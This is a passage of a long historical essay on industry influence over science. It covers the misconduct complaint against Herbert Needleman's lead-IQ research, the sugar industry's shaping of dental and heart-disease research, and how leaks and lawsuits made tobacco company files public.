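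In 1983 an expert panel convened by the EPA concluded that the study, as published, neither supported nor refuted a link between low-level lead and children's intelligence. The panel asked for new analyses. Needleman and the EPA's own policy office each carried some out, and the agency later said these confirmed a significant association between lead in teeth and lower IQ. Needleman quotes this later statement as if it were the 1983 verdict, but it cites work from 1984 and 1985. The critics had found real weaknesses in the published analysis, and the main result held when researchers corrected them.

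### The misconduct complaint

In 1990 the Department of Justice asked Needleman to help with a lawsuit over lead pollution at Midvale, Utah. The defendant companies hired Ernhart as an expert witness, along with Sandra Scarr, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who had sat on the EPA's panel. Ernhart and Scarr spent two days in Needleman's laboratory going through his printouts. The case ended before trial in a $63 million settlement to pay for cleaning up the site.

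Ernhart and Scarr then wrote a long document accusing Needleman of unscientific conduct. Their lawyer, David Geneson, sent it to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. His firm, Hunton & Williams, had represented Ethyl and DuPont when they opposed the regulation of leaded gasoline. Needleman says that defence lawyers in several other lead cases also received the document. Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson (1993) defend themselves in *On Being a Whistleblower*, arguing that scientists have a duty to report signs of misconduct and pointing out that Needleman's study was highly influential.

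In 1991 the NIH told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, to investigate the charges. A three-member panel reran his analyses and got the same results. That December it reported finding no fraud, falsification or plagiarism, but said it could not rule out misrepresentation. It thought he might have chosen statistical models that exaggerated the effect of lead, or selected children in a biased way. A government investigator quoted in Newsweek's *Lead Lies and Data Tape* doubted that a dispute about statistical models could amount to misconduct. Federal rules excluded honest differences in interpreting data from the definition of misconduct.

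The university wanted to hold the next stage in private. Needleman asked for an open hearing, the faculty senate voted unanimously for one, and nearly 400 scientists signed a petition. He also sued. The university's research-integrity officer told Education Week (1992) that it had agreed to break with its policy because of the lawsuit.

Needleman questioned his accusers himself at the hearing in April 1992. Scarr had told an audience six months earlier that somebody had "massaged" his data, "to put it mildly", but she now agreed with the chairman that she had grounds for suspicion and no specific charge of misconduct. Ernhart would not say who was paying her legal bills, or whether she had decided before seeing Needleman's data that he had misrepresented it. A newspaper reported that a trust fund was covering both women's legal costs and that neither knew who had contributed to it.

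Needleman answered the charge of biased selection by pointing to a line of computer code that appeared 24 times in the printouts. The line excluded every child with a head injury, earlier lead poisoning or a second language at home. He said this proved that his team had set the criteria before the study began. It doesn't quite prove that, because the team could have written the rule later. But because the code applied the same rule to every child, it is good evidence that the team did not remove children with inconvenient results one at a time.

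### What the investigators found

In May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no scientific misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity, which had taken over such cases from the NIH, accepted this result in 1994. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) names Needleman when it records that decision. Elsewhere it summarises a case that is almost certainly his, without giving a name, and reports these findings:

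- The university concluded that the researcher had not biased his results.
- The published description of the study's procedures was inaccurate, and the university recommended that he correct it.
- The university also recommended that he make the complete data available to any interested scholar.
- Three points were in the wrong place on a graph that supported his hypothesis.
- The federal office considered this evidence insufficient for a finding of misconduct.

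People on both sides have overstated this outcome. Heinz Awards' *Herbert Needleman*, the citation for an award he later received, says he was "exonerated", which is true of the misconduct charge but leaves out the corrections. Fox News' *Integrity in Science Award Is Neither*, a hostile opinion column, quotes the federal office as calling his results "difficult to explain as honest error". If the quotation is fair, somebody in the office suspected worse than carelessness, but the office did not find misconduct. The errors were serious enough to need correcting in print, but Valley News' obituary says the federal investigation did not find that they had influenced his conclusions.

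### The 2005 pooled analysis

By then other researchers had begun following children from birth, testing their blood repeatedly instead of measuring the lead in their shed baby teeth. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) combined seven of these studies, with 1,333 children in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. Needleman was one of the 16 authors, but none of the children came from his 1979 study. The analysis adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and a score for how much care and stimulation the home provided.

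| Increase in blood lead, micrograms per decilitre | Estimated loss of IQ points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| 2.4 to 30 (whole range) | 6.9 | 4.2 to 9.4 |

These estimates come from a logarithmic curve, which fitted the data better than a straight line. When blood lead rises from *a* to *b*, the estimated loss is 2.7 × ln(*b*/*a*) IQ points, so each doubling lowers IQ by about 1.9 points. The first few micrograms therefore do the most damage, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

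The results also show that Ernhart was right to worry about confounding. Adjusting for measured differences between families reduced the multiplier in that formula from 4.66 to 2.70, so those differences accounted for about 42% of the raw association. A factor that nobody measured well could still explain some of the rest.

Ernhart had contributed the data from Cleveland and helped plan the analysis, but she withdrew as an author because she disagreed with its conclusions. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, accepted that the data showed a loss of about two IQ points between 10 and 20 micrograms. She suggested that poorly measured home conditions might explain the loss, or that less able children might swallow more lead. She was most critical of the claim about very low exposure, which depended on 103 children whose measured blood lead had never reached 7.5 micrograms.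 Two-thirds of them came from Rochester, New York, where researchers had scored homes when the children were two rather than five or six. She also said that colleagues had refused her requests for more information on the unpublished Rochester data.

Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the result for the 103 children held after they adjusted for the other variables she had named. They also said that leaving out Rochester changed the overall estimate by less than 3%. The coefficient in their original paper implies a change closer to 13%, which would still leave a clear effect. But neither figure resolves her point about very low exposure, because only 34 of the 103 children remain without Rochester. The Rochester results appeared later in *Blood Lead Concentrations < 10 μg/dL and Child Intelligence at 6 Years*. After adjustment, children with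 a lifetime average between 5 and 10 μg/dL scored 4.9 points lower than children below 5.

The pooled analysis also contained mistakes. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues published a correction, *Erratum*, in 2019, explaining that they had used the wrong type of IQ score for the Boston children and had entered some of those children's blood lead values 2 micrograms too high. The correction changed the estimates slightly but not the conclusions. Other researchers who reanalysed the data in 2013 had also found small errors, but they still found lower IQs among children whose measured blood lead never exceeded 7 micrograms.

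The remaining scientific dispute concerns exposure below about 5 micrograms. Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof (2020), in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*, reanalysed the same seven studies for the consultancy Ramboll. They argue that differences between families could equal or hide the effect of lead at those levels, though they say the data are too limited for firm predictions. Their doubt is reasonable because few of the 1,333 children had so little lead, but it hardly affects Needleman's original finding, which was about children with far more.

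### Hostile scrutiny and harassment

Needleman thought his case was part of a pattern. He writes that in 1943 the Lead Industries Association threatened Randolph Byers, a paediatric neurologist, with a million-dollar lawsuit for suggesting that undetected lead poisoning might explain some children's trouble at school. He also mentions the threats to Clair Patterson's career. It may be easier for a sponsor to attack one prominent scientist than to dispute a whole field, and the attack can discourage others even if it fails. The proceedings against Needleman lasted more than two years. In *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, he told Goodman that he had "no original ideas" during that time.

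Ernhart's criticism as a whole is hard to call harassment. She was still making similar objections in 2006, even though doing so meant losing her place on an important paper, so she probably believed them. Some of her objections were right, and later studies were better partly because they addressed them. No internal document like the tobacco companies' memos has shown that the lead industry planned the misconduct complaint.

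The complaint is harder to defend. Its main charges were about confounding, selection and multiple tests. The EPA had already reviewed these issues, and a journal could have dealt with them by printing a critique and a reply. Scarr and Ernhart instead asked for an investigation that could have ended Needleman's career. They had help from a law firm that had worked for lead companies and money from donors they could not name. When Needleman questioned them, they could not point to a specific act of misconduct. They did have grounds to ask for a correction, because his description of his methods was wrong.

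Needleman refused to give the industry his data, which made such a dispute more likely. As a result, his fiercest critics first saw his printouts while working as paid witnesses in a lawsuit. Van Landingham and her colleagues had the full data from the seven later studies, so they could test their own objections without accusing anyone.

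## Sugar, tooth decay and heart disease

American sugar companies founded the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco companies set up their research committee. The foundation paid university scientists to study sugar and health. By 1950 it knew that dentists had good evidence that sugar causes tooth decay. The idea that sugar also causes heart disease had much less support, and in the 1960s most heart researchers were more worried about fat.

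Tobacco companies' files mostly became public through lawsuits, but the sugar industry's turned up in university archives. Cristin Kearns, a dentist, found them. In 2007 she heard a speaker at a dental conference on diabetes say that no evidence linked sugar to chronic disease, and she quit her job to look for the industry's records, according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*. In 2010 she searched Google for the foundation's later name and the word "archives", which led her to the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had sat on the foundation's scientific advisory board from 1959 until his death in 1971. The papers, kept by the University of Illinois, included 319 documents about the foundation, totaling 1,551 pages.

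Kearns published her work on these papers, and on the letters she found at Harvard, with colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco. One of them, Stanton Glantz, had written about the tobacco industry's attack on Hirayama. Their evidence has gaps. Adams's files contain what the foundation sent to one adviser, so they may leave out decisions its executives made among themselves. Most of the people who could have explained the letters had died.

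### Preventing tooth decay without eating less sugar

Bacteria on the teeth feed on sugar and produce acid, which causes decay. In the 1960s scientists at the National Institute of Dental Research, a US government agency, identified one species, *Streptococcus mutans*, as a major cause of decay. It turns sucrose into dextrans, sticky molecules that help the bacteria cling to the teeth, so sucrose seemed more harmful to teeth than other sugars.

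In its 1950 annual report, the foundation accepted that there was evidence that sugar harmed teeth, and said its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". It also acknowledged that most dentists had until recently thought cutting down on carbohydrates, especially sugar, was the only practical method. The foundation was therefore trying to shape the research agenda rather than to create doubt.

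The search for such methods may have begun before the foundation existed. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (Neurath, 2025) traces it to 1930, when an association of sugar refiners began paying the chemist Gerald Cox to study tooth decay in rats. In 1939 Cox became the first person to publicly propose that towns add fluoride to their drinking water. Neurath works for the American Environmental Health Studies Project and openly opposes fluoridation, so his history is best read as advocacy, although it cites many original documents. By his own account, the refiners were ending their funding in 1935, before Cox's fluoride experiments had worked. The industry's interest in fluoride is also not evidence against fluoride, since sugar companies would have benefited from a remedy that worked.

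The government's plans soon made the question urgent for the industry. In 1966 the dental institute's director told President Lyndon Johnson that ten years of faster research could make it possible to virtually eradicate tooth decay. The next year the institute's advisory council proposed three approaches: making the bacteria less harmful, delivering fluoride and changing what people ate. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the institute, was already developing an animal test to compare how much decay different foods caused, and sugary foods would probably have ranked near the top.

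Between 1967 and 1970 the foundation gave $12,000 to Project 269, led by Bertram Cohen at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Chocolate and confectionery companies supplied most of the project's $120,000 annual budget. Cohen used monkeys to work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes called dextranases that break up the sticky dextrans. If either succeeded, people could carry on eating sugar. In 1968 he told the *Montreal Gazette* that it would be far better to eliminate sugar's harmful effects than to deny people pleasure. The newspaper reported that the Nuffield Foundation had paid for his building, but did not mention the sugar and confectionery money.

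This was reasonable research, though unlikely to succeed. Dextranases had shown some promise in rodents. The vaccine looked less hopeful, because an earlier one had failed in hamsters, and by 1962 the institute's own scientists were suggesting that other measures would be needed. The foundation heard similar doubts at a symposium in June 1969 from a speaker it had invited, G. Neil Jenkins of the University of Newcastle's dental school. He said the enzyme was too unstable to be of much use and that scientists might be exaggerating the importance of dextrans. He thought fluoridation was the only well-established method that required no effort from patients. A few months later the foundation promoted the enzymes and the vaccine to the government anyway.

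### The 1971 National Caries Program

These plans led to the government's National Caries Program ("caries" is the medical term for tooth decay). While officials were designing it, the foundation strengthened its ties to them. In 1968 it chose Philip Ross, a former head of research grants at the dental institute, as its president and moved its headquarters from New York to Bethesda, Maryland, near the National Institutes of Health. In October 1969 the steering committee for the government programme met to discuss research priorities. The same month, the foundation convened its own panel on tooth decay, and eight of the committee's nine members sat on it. The only member who did not was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had singled out sucrose as the worst sugar for one common type of cavity.

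Late in 1969 the foundation sent the government's task force a report on research into tooth decay. The report accepted that sugar was a cause but played down the chances of getting people to eat less of it. In 1971 the dental institute published its call for research proposals. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* compares the two documents line by line and finds that 78% of the foundation's report went into the call. Of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, 110, or 40%, came from the report. The institute copied about a third of those 110 lines word for word and closely paraphrased the rest.

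The call left out the test for ranking foods. Members of the foundation's panel had recommended studying how much decay starchy and sugary foods caused, but the foundation did not list this among the main approaches in its summary of the meeting. In March 1970 Basil Bibby, a member of both the panel and the government's committee, reviewed 12 possible tests at a government workshop. He wanted a quick, cheap test so that parents could be warned about the worst snacks. The participants disagreed about which test was best, but nobody argued against developing one.

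A sponsor's own sentences rarely appear in a government research plan, and their presence here is much better evidence of influence than a large budget would be. Still, the institute might have chosen the same priorities without the foundation's report. In September 1969, before the foundation submitted the report, the institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, told a foundation symposium that eliminating sucrose would work in theory but was "not practical as a public health measure". The steering committee's priorities that October also closely resembled the final list. The foundation had consulted these officials, so its report may have repeated some of their own views. Kearns and her co-authors say it is not clear why the institute thought reducing sugar intake was impractical. Officials may simply have doubted that Americans would give up sweets.

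Most of the favoured research was unsuccessful. By 1976 dextranase mouth rinses had failed in people, and by 1978 the institute had ended trials of phosphates added to food. Protective sealants and fluoride applied directly to the teeth did better. The programme had aimed to eradicate tooth decay, but a 1980 survey found that 64% of children still had some, although decay in children had fallen by over 30% since the early 1970s.

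Bibby recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved only one or two small grants for research on foods, and hundreds of generous ones for work with what he called "so-called high scientific content". He had spent much of his career testing foods, so he was not a neutral judge. But the institute paid for most American dental research, and he said no group in the country could afford to study foods properly without its money. The institute finally began developing an animal test in 1977. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause tooth decay. Industry lobbying did a lot to defeat the proposal, and the lack of an agreed test also contributed.

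### Project 226 and the Harvard review

Growing concern about fat and heart disease was an opportunity for the sugar industry. In 1954 the foundation's president said in a speech that Americans who ate less fat would have to eat something else, and that sugar consumption per person could rise by a third.

Ten years later, John Hickson, the foundation's vice president and research director, worried about reports that sugar was a less desirable source of calories than other carbohydrates. He recommended that the industry fund its own studies, and he planned, before any of them had been done, to "publish the data and refute our detractors".

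In June 1965 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published several papers linking sucrose to heart disease, and on 11 July the *New York Herald Tribune* devoted a full page to them. Two days later the foundation's executive committee approved Project 226, a review of the literature by Mark Hegsted and Robert McGandy of Harvard. Frederick Stare, who chaired their department and was an ad hoc member of the foundation's board, was to oversee the review. The foundation first offered Hegsted $500 and McGandy $1,000, and eventually paid $6,500 in all.

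Later that July, Hegsted asked Hickson for relevant articles. Most of the articles Hickson sent reported findings that threatened the industry, and Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz infer in their 2016 paper that he expected the reviewers to criticise these findings. Hickson also wrote that the foundation was particularly interested in the claims about sucrose. Hegsted replied that he and his colleagues were well aware of this and would cover the subject "as well as we can".

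By April 1966 the review was late. Hegsted explained that researchers in Iowa kept publishing evidence against sugar, and that after each paper the reviewers had to "rework a section in rebuttal". This is the most damaging remark in the letters, because it suggests that the reviewers had decided to rebut new papers before reading them. However, scientists also talk this way about rivals they believe are wrong, so the remark does not show that Hegsted argued as he did because he was paid.

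Hickson saw drafts of the review and in September 1966 asked for another draft. He later told Hegsted that the review was "quite what we had in mind". No document shows that he edited the text. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967, without any mention that the foundation had paid for it.

### A stricter standard for sugar

A review can reasonably find fault with every study that implicates sugar, as long as it examines the studies that implicate fat just as closely. Kearns and her co-authors argue that this review was less critical of the fat studies. MPR News' *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists to point blame* gives several examples.

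The Harvard reviewers dismissed epidemiological studies of sugar because of possible confounding. This objection was fair, but it applied equally to the epidemiological studies of fat that they relied on.

They applied a similar double standard to experiments. They rejected one in which rats ate a diet high in sugar and low in fat because people rarely eat such diets. They also dismissed a study in which people who ate less sugar and more vegetables had better health, saying the change was not feasible. Feasibility matters to a doctor advising patients, but the result is evidence about diet and disease whether or not most people would agree to eat that way. A better criticism would have been that it is hard to tell whether the sugar or the vegetables made the difference.

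The review also treated cholesterol in the blood as the main sign of heart disease risk. Saturated fat raises cholesterol, but researchers suspected that sugar mainly raised triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood, so the review gave little weight to trials that found this effect. Focusing on cholesterol was reasonable in the 1960s, because more evidence linked it to heart disease. But readers needed to know that this choice made sugar look safer, whatever the trials of triglycerides found.

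The review concluded that eating less fat was "no doubt" the best dietary way to prevent coronary heart disease. It described the supporting studies on fat in little detail and gave no numerical results, so readers could not easily check whether those studies had the same weaknesses as the ones on sugar.

### Project 259

Some researchers suspected that sugar and starch affect blood fats differently because of bacteria in the gut. The Harvard review mentioned experiments in which rats fed starch had lower cholesterol than rats fed sucrose. Adding an antibiotic raised cholesterol in the starch-fed rats but not in the sucrose-fed rats, which suggested that bacteria were involved. Hickson wrote to Hegsted in 1965 that a related finding about bacteria had "disturbed me for some time". The foundation seems to have wanted to know whether bacteria explained the difference, at least at first.

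*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes Project 259, which the sugar industry launched next, in 1968, under W.F.R. Pover, a biochemist at the University of Birmingham in England. Pover used germ-free rats, which scientists raise in sealed isolators so that they have no gut bacteria. He planned to feed the rats a high-sugar diet and measure their blood fats, then expose the same rats to bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides rose only the second time, that would mean sugar needs gut bacteria to raise them. He also planned to test a starch diet.

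The equipment arrived late, so Pover began with smaller studies, and one of these produced the first unwelcome finding. The urine of rats fed sucrose contained less of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on an ordinary diet. Other scientists had associated high levels of this enzyme in urine with bladder cancer. In September 1969 an internal foundation report called Pover's result one of the first demonstrations of "a biological difference between sucrose and starch fed rats".

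Under a 1958 law, the Food and Drug Administration could no longer treat a food as generally safe if it caused cancer in animals. In October 1969 the agency withdrew that status from cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that had taken customers from sugar, because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours. Kearns and her co-authors think sugar would probably have come under similar scrutiny if the foundation had disclosed Pover's finding. But Pover had found a difference in the urine, not a tumour. The ordinary diet contained soybean meal, fish meal and yeast as well as cereals, so something other than starch could have caused the difference.

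Pover reported the second finding in August 1970. Triglycerides had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on the high-sugar diet, with no overlap between their levels and those of rats on the ordinary diet. This suggested that sugar raises triglycerides only when gut bacteria are present, as they are in people. The foundation itself drew this conclusion in a 1974 report, which suggested that bacteria turn sucrose into fatty acids, which the body then makes into triglycerides.

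This result was also preliminary. According to the 2017 paper's summary, the comparison rats had both normal gut bacteria and a different diet, so the experiment could not yet separate the effects of bacteria and food. Pover had not fed the rats the starch diet or exposed the germ-free ones to bacteria. He said he needed about 18 weeks to finish, about 12 more than the foundation had agreed to pay for.

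In September 1970 Hickson assessed the foundation's projects for industry executives and rated the value of Project 259 as "nil". The foundation did not approve the extra 12 weeks needed to finish the experiment. It had already spent $29,304 over 27 months, and at that rate the extra weeks would have cost about $3,000.

The small sum makes it harder to believe that the foundation stopped only to save money. The foundation also seems not to have doubted the quality of the work, since its representatives had visited the laboratory and it treated the findings as meaningful in its reports. But it also had ordinary reasons to drop the project. The work was late and had already had one extension, and the foundation was reviewing all its research after a reorganisation. Kearns and colleagues say it is plausible that the foundation expected the decision to prevent damaging results from being published,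 but they do not claim to have a document showing this.

They also do not know why Pover's results stayed unpublished. He hoped to find another funder and may have failed, or he may have finished the work and had nothing fit to publish. According to the 1974 report, triglycerides rose in rats with normal bacteria on a sucrose diet, a result Pover had not reported in 1970. Either he did more work or the foundation's staff filled in the result they expected. Philip Morris forbade Victor DeNoble to publish his paper on nicotine, but there is no evidence that the foundation did the same to Pover. It seems more likely than not that the foundation withdrew the money because it disliked the results, and if so, this was suppression. In any case, the foundation did not tell the public what it had learned from the project, though it could have.

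### The "sugar conspiracy" dispute

After Kearns and her colleagues published their 2016 paper on the Harvard review, many journalists reported that the sugar industry had tricked Americans into fearing fat. Two historians of public health, Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), argued in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that critics had overstated the similarity to the tobacco industry and judged the scientists of the 1960s by later standards.

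Their main argument is that Hegsted had reached his view of fat before he received the sugar industry's money. He had just finished a study showing that saturated fat, from foods such as butter, raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for the study and was dismayed by the result, which Hegsted published against its interests. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, the sugar industry learned of these findings and then paid the Harvard group to review the literature and expand on its theories.

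They also point out that food companies routinely funded nutrition research, including work by scientists who blamed sugar. Journals did not require authors to disclose this funding. The American Heart Association had already advised Americans to limit saturated fat, while the case against sugar had far less evidence and few expert supporters.

Others have defended Hegsted's character. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *The reality behind the 'Big Sugar' conspiracy theory* quotes the Harvard nutritionist Walter Willett, who called him "hard-nosed" and said he had a record of standing up to industry. The Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the 'Big Sugar' Conspiracy Theory*, a commentary from an advocacy group, notes that Hegsted helped to draft dietary goals for the United States in 1977 that recommended eating 40% less sugar, which he would probably not have done if the sugar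 industry had controlled him.

Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that Hegsted's beliefs and his treatment of the dairy industry were irrelevant to whether his review was biased. They added that scientists in the 1960s also had a duty to judge all evidence by the same criteria. They said they had concluded only that the industry may have had a long history of influence, not that the review changed the course of nutrition science or policy.

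Johns and Oppenheimer answered that Kearns's group had gone much further in interviews. One member of the group had told a reporter that the industry had managed to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". The published paper was more careful, but far more people read the news coverage, so Johns and Oppenheimer were right to respond to both.

They also answered the charge of a double standard. Reviewers in the 1960s typically mixed published findings with their own expert opinion. Partly to limit this, scientists later developed systematic reviews, which follow set rules for finding and judging studies. Someone already convinced that fat causes heart disease will notice flaws in studies of sugar more readily than flaws in studies of fat, whether or not anyone pays him. The double standard shows that the review was biased, but not that money caused the bias.

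Hegsted's record suggests that the payment probably did not change his mind, and the foundation did not need it to. The dairy industry had paid for an experiment without knowing how it would turn out, and the result went against its interests. The sugar industry instead chose reviewers whose views it already knew, gave them papers to criticise, and then read their drafts. Tobacco companies used a similar method when they recruited scientists who already doubted the dangers of second-hand smoke.

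Johns and Oppenheimer say there is no evidence that the review would have been different without the sugar industry's support. That may be true of its conclusions, but without the money the Harvard group might not have written a review at all, or might have put less effort into answering the case against sugar.

The historians' point about disclosure is a better defence of Hegsted than of the foundation. He broke no rule of the journal, but doctors who read the review would have wanted to know that a sugar trade group had commissioned it and chosen some of its targets. In 2016 the Sugar Association, a related trade group, said that the foundation "should have exercised greater transparency", but added that disclosure was not the norm when the review was published, according to the MPR News report.

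There is much less evidence that the review changed policy. It could not have caused the Heart Association's advice, which came first. It may have discouraged scientists from studying sugar, but showing this would require evidence such as a funding committee turning down a proposal because of the review. Johns and Oppenheimer see no good reason to think this one review meaningfully changed the course of nutrition research, though they do not claim that the sugar industry had no influence on it. Dairy and meat companies were also paying for research, and according to Science-Based Medicine's *sugar industry research*, it is doubtful that anyone can tell what the net effect was.

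The caries programme is stronger evidence of influence on policy than the Harvard review, because the foundation's text was copied into a government document. Johns and Oppenheimer wrote mainly about heart disease, and their arguments do not account for the copying.

In 1976 the Sugar Association won an award from the Public Relations Society of America for a campaign to defend sugar's reputation. Stare, the Harvard chairman, led a survey of the scientific literature for the campaign, which described sugar as safe, except that certain forms contributed to tooth decay. The association also distributed 25,000 reprints of a series of papers by its medical advisers, offered doctors to television programmes and planned to have experts speak for the industry. *In defense of sugar* (Kearns, Glantz and Apollonio, 2019) concludes that the campaign limited the spread of policies to restrict sugar.

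In its award application, the association said that attacks in the press had fallen sharply and that two favourable scientific reviews, one of them for the Food and Drug Administration, made legal restrictions unlikely. It had reason to exaggerate its results to win a publicity award. The application is good evidence of what the association did, but not of how the two reviews would have turned out without the campaign.

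### Sugar and heart disease since then

The case against sugar has grown stronger since 1967. In UCSF's *sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016), Laura Schmidt, one of Kearns's co-authors, said considerable evidence linked added sugars to high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. Science News' *Sugar industry sought to sugarcoat causes of heart disease* cited 2016 estimates that diets high in added sugar carry three times the risk of death from cardiovascular disease.

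Estimates like this generally come from following people who choose their own diets, so confounding is still a concern. By Cornfield's algebra, a single hidden factor could account for a threefold risk only if it were more than three times as common among people who eat a lot of sugar as among those who eat little. That condition is hard to meet, but several smaller differences in how people live could together explain part of the increased risk. The evidence is good enough to take sugar seriously as a cause of heart disease, though it is much weaker than the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

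Triglycerides also turned out to matter more than the Harvard review suggested. In their reply to the historians, Kearns and her colleagues cite a 2015 federal report to support the view that sugar raises triglycerides and that high triglycerides are a risk factor for disease. But in 2017 scientists still disagreed about whether sugar affects blood fats differently from starch. Authors with food-industry ties tended to doubt that it does, while others tended to find a difference. Reviews of sweet drinks show a similar split.

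Science-Based Medicine concludes that eating too much sugar and eating too much fat both raise the risk of heart disease. Hegsted's warning about saturated fat was therefore a better guide than his dismissal of sugar. In 2016 the Sugar Association said that sugar "does not have a unique role in heart disease". This could be true even if sugar does cause heart disease, since many other things do too.

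The evidence on teeth remains the clearest. In 2015 the World Health Organization recommended that people get less than 10% of their calories from free sugars, which include added sugar and the sugar in honey, syrups and fruit juice. The 2014 draft of this guideline relied largely on evidence about tooth decay rather than heart disease. The World Sugar Research Organisation, which grew out of the Sugar Research Foundation, objected to the draft and recommended measures such as regular use of fluoride toothpaste instead of limits on sugar.

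## How lawsuits, leaks and archives opened the files

Cristin Kearns found the sugar industry's letters by searching university libraries. Lawsuits made most of the tobacco industry's files public, and one important set became public because a law firm's employee smuggled it out.

Published research could not have replaced these files, because it can show that a company is wrong but not that the company knows it. Tobacco companies, for example, sold low-tar cigarettes as a safer choice, but smokers who switched took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in more tar than advertised. Outside researchers could show that the cigarettes were no safer, but not that the companies already knew. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described internal documents indicating that the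 companies were aware of the problem by the late 1960s and early 1970s. For some time they apparently understood it better than health officials did.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. The other side must search its files, hand over what it finds and list anything it withholds as legally privileged, and the judge settles disputes. Discovery is slow and expensive, and the public may still learn nothing from it, because courts often issue protective orders that forbid lawyers to share what they receive.

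Until the 1990s, most people who sued tobacco companies were individual smokers or their families, and few could afford a long fight over documents. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in a 1988 memo that the company had won cases by making the other side spend all its money.

The first large release of internal papers came from a leak rather than legal discovery. In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired Merrell Williams to help sort documents for its client, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In 1993, after heart surgery, he returned copies and demanded money from the company, which sued him instead. In May 1994 the *New York Times* reported on some of the papers, and Stanton Glantz, at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of them from a sender using the name "Mr. Butts".

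Williams's mixed motives did not make the papers less reliable. Brown & Williamson effectively admitted that they were genuine when it went to court to get them back as stolen property. A California judge refused the request in 1995, and the university put the papers on the internet that summer.

In a 1963 memo among the papers, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994, a few weeks before the leak, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The memo shows that Yeaman had accepted that nicotine was addictive three decades before his company's chief executive denied it. It does not prove that any of the seven was lying, since Yeaman wrote it so much earlier and for only one of the companies.

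### The Minnesota depository

In August 1994 Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. These plaintiffs had more money than an individual smoker, and the companies could not argue that they had chosen to smoke.

Humphrey's lawyers centred the case on documents. They asked for the computer indexes that the companies' own lawyers had built to search the files, and Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to produce them. If the other side has no index, a company can comply with a request by delivering so much paper that nobody finds the important pages. The defendants eventually produced about 35 million pages, which went into depositories in Minneapolis and, for British American Tobacco's files, Guildford, England.

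The companies still withheld many documents as privileged. Privilege exists so that clients can tell their lawyers the truth, and it also covers material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. But a laboratory report does not become legal advice just because a scientist sends it to a lawyer. The leaked papers showed that Brown & Williamson's lawyers had proposed routing research from its sister company, British American Tobacco, through lawyers so that Brown & Williamson could claim privilege. In 1985 one of the company's lawyers, Kendrick Wells, suggested removing some scientific papers from the files as "deadwood" and advised against making any notes about the removal.

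The tobacco companies had shared information with each other as joint defendants since the first smoking lawsuits in 1954, and they claimed privilege for these exchanges too. The same secrecy protected the special projects that lawyers selected for the Council for Tobacco Research.

Courts can lift privilege under the crime-fraud exception when a client has used a lawyer's services to commit or hide a crime or fraud. The best evidence of the fraud may be in the documents the client is withholding, so a judge first asks for preliminary evidence from other sources. In 1992 Lee Sarokin, the federal judge who had called the council a hoax, found such evidence in a New Jersey case and ordered the release of some special-projects papers. An appeals court overturned his order. It also removed him from the case because his harsh language about the industry made him appear biased.

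The attempt in Minnesota was more successful. The plaintiffs' lawyers compared what the industry had promised the public with what its scientists had discovered and how its lawyers had handled the research. Judge Fitzpatrick accepted this as preliminary evidence of fraud. There were too many disputed documents to read them all, so he had them sorted into categories, and a court-appointed lawyer, called a special master, examined samples from each. This was quick enough to be practical, but the court could release a privileged letter because of the other papers in its category.

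Liggett, a defendant and the smallest of the big cigarette makers, broke with the other companies in 1996 and 1997, settled with the states and handed over papers, including some that the others regarded as jointly privileged. The United States filed a brief in the Minnesota case supporting the release of documents and lists of privileged papers that the public had not yet seen. In April 1998 the Supreme Court declined to block the release of about 39,000 documents that the companies had claimed were privileged, and a congressional committee put them online.

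The companies settled the case on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to start deliberating. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion and to keep the depositories open to the public, which let anyone read much of the evidence.

### The 1998 settlement and the San Francisco archive

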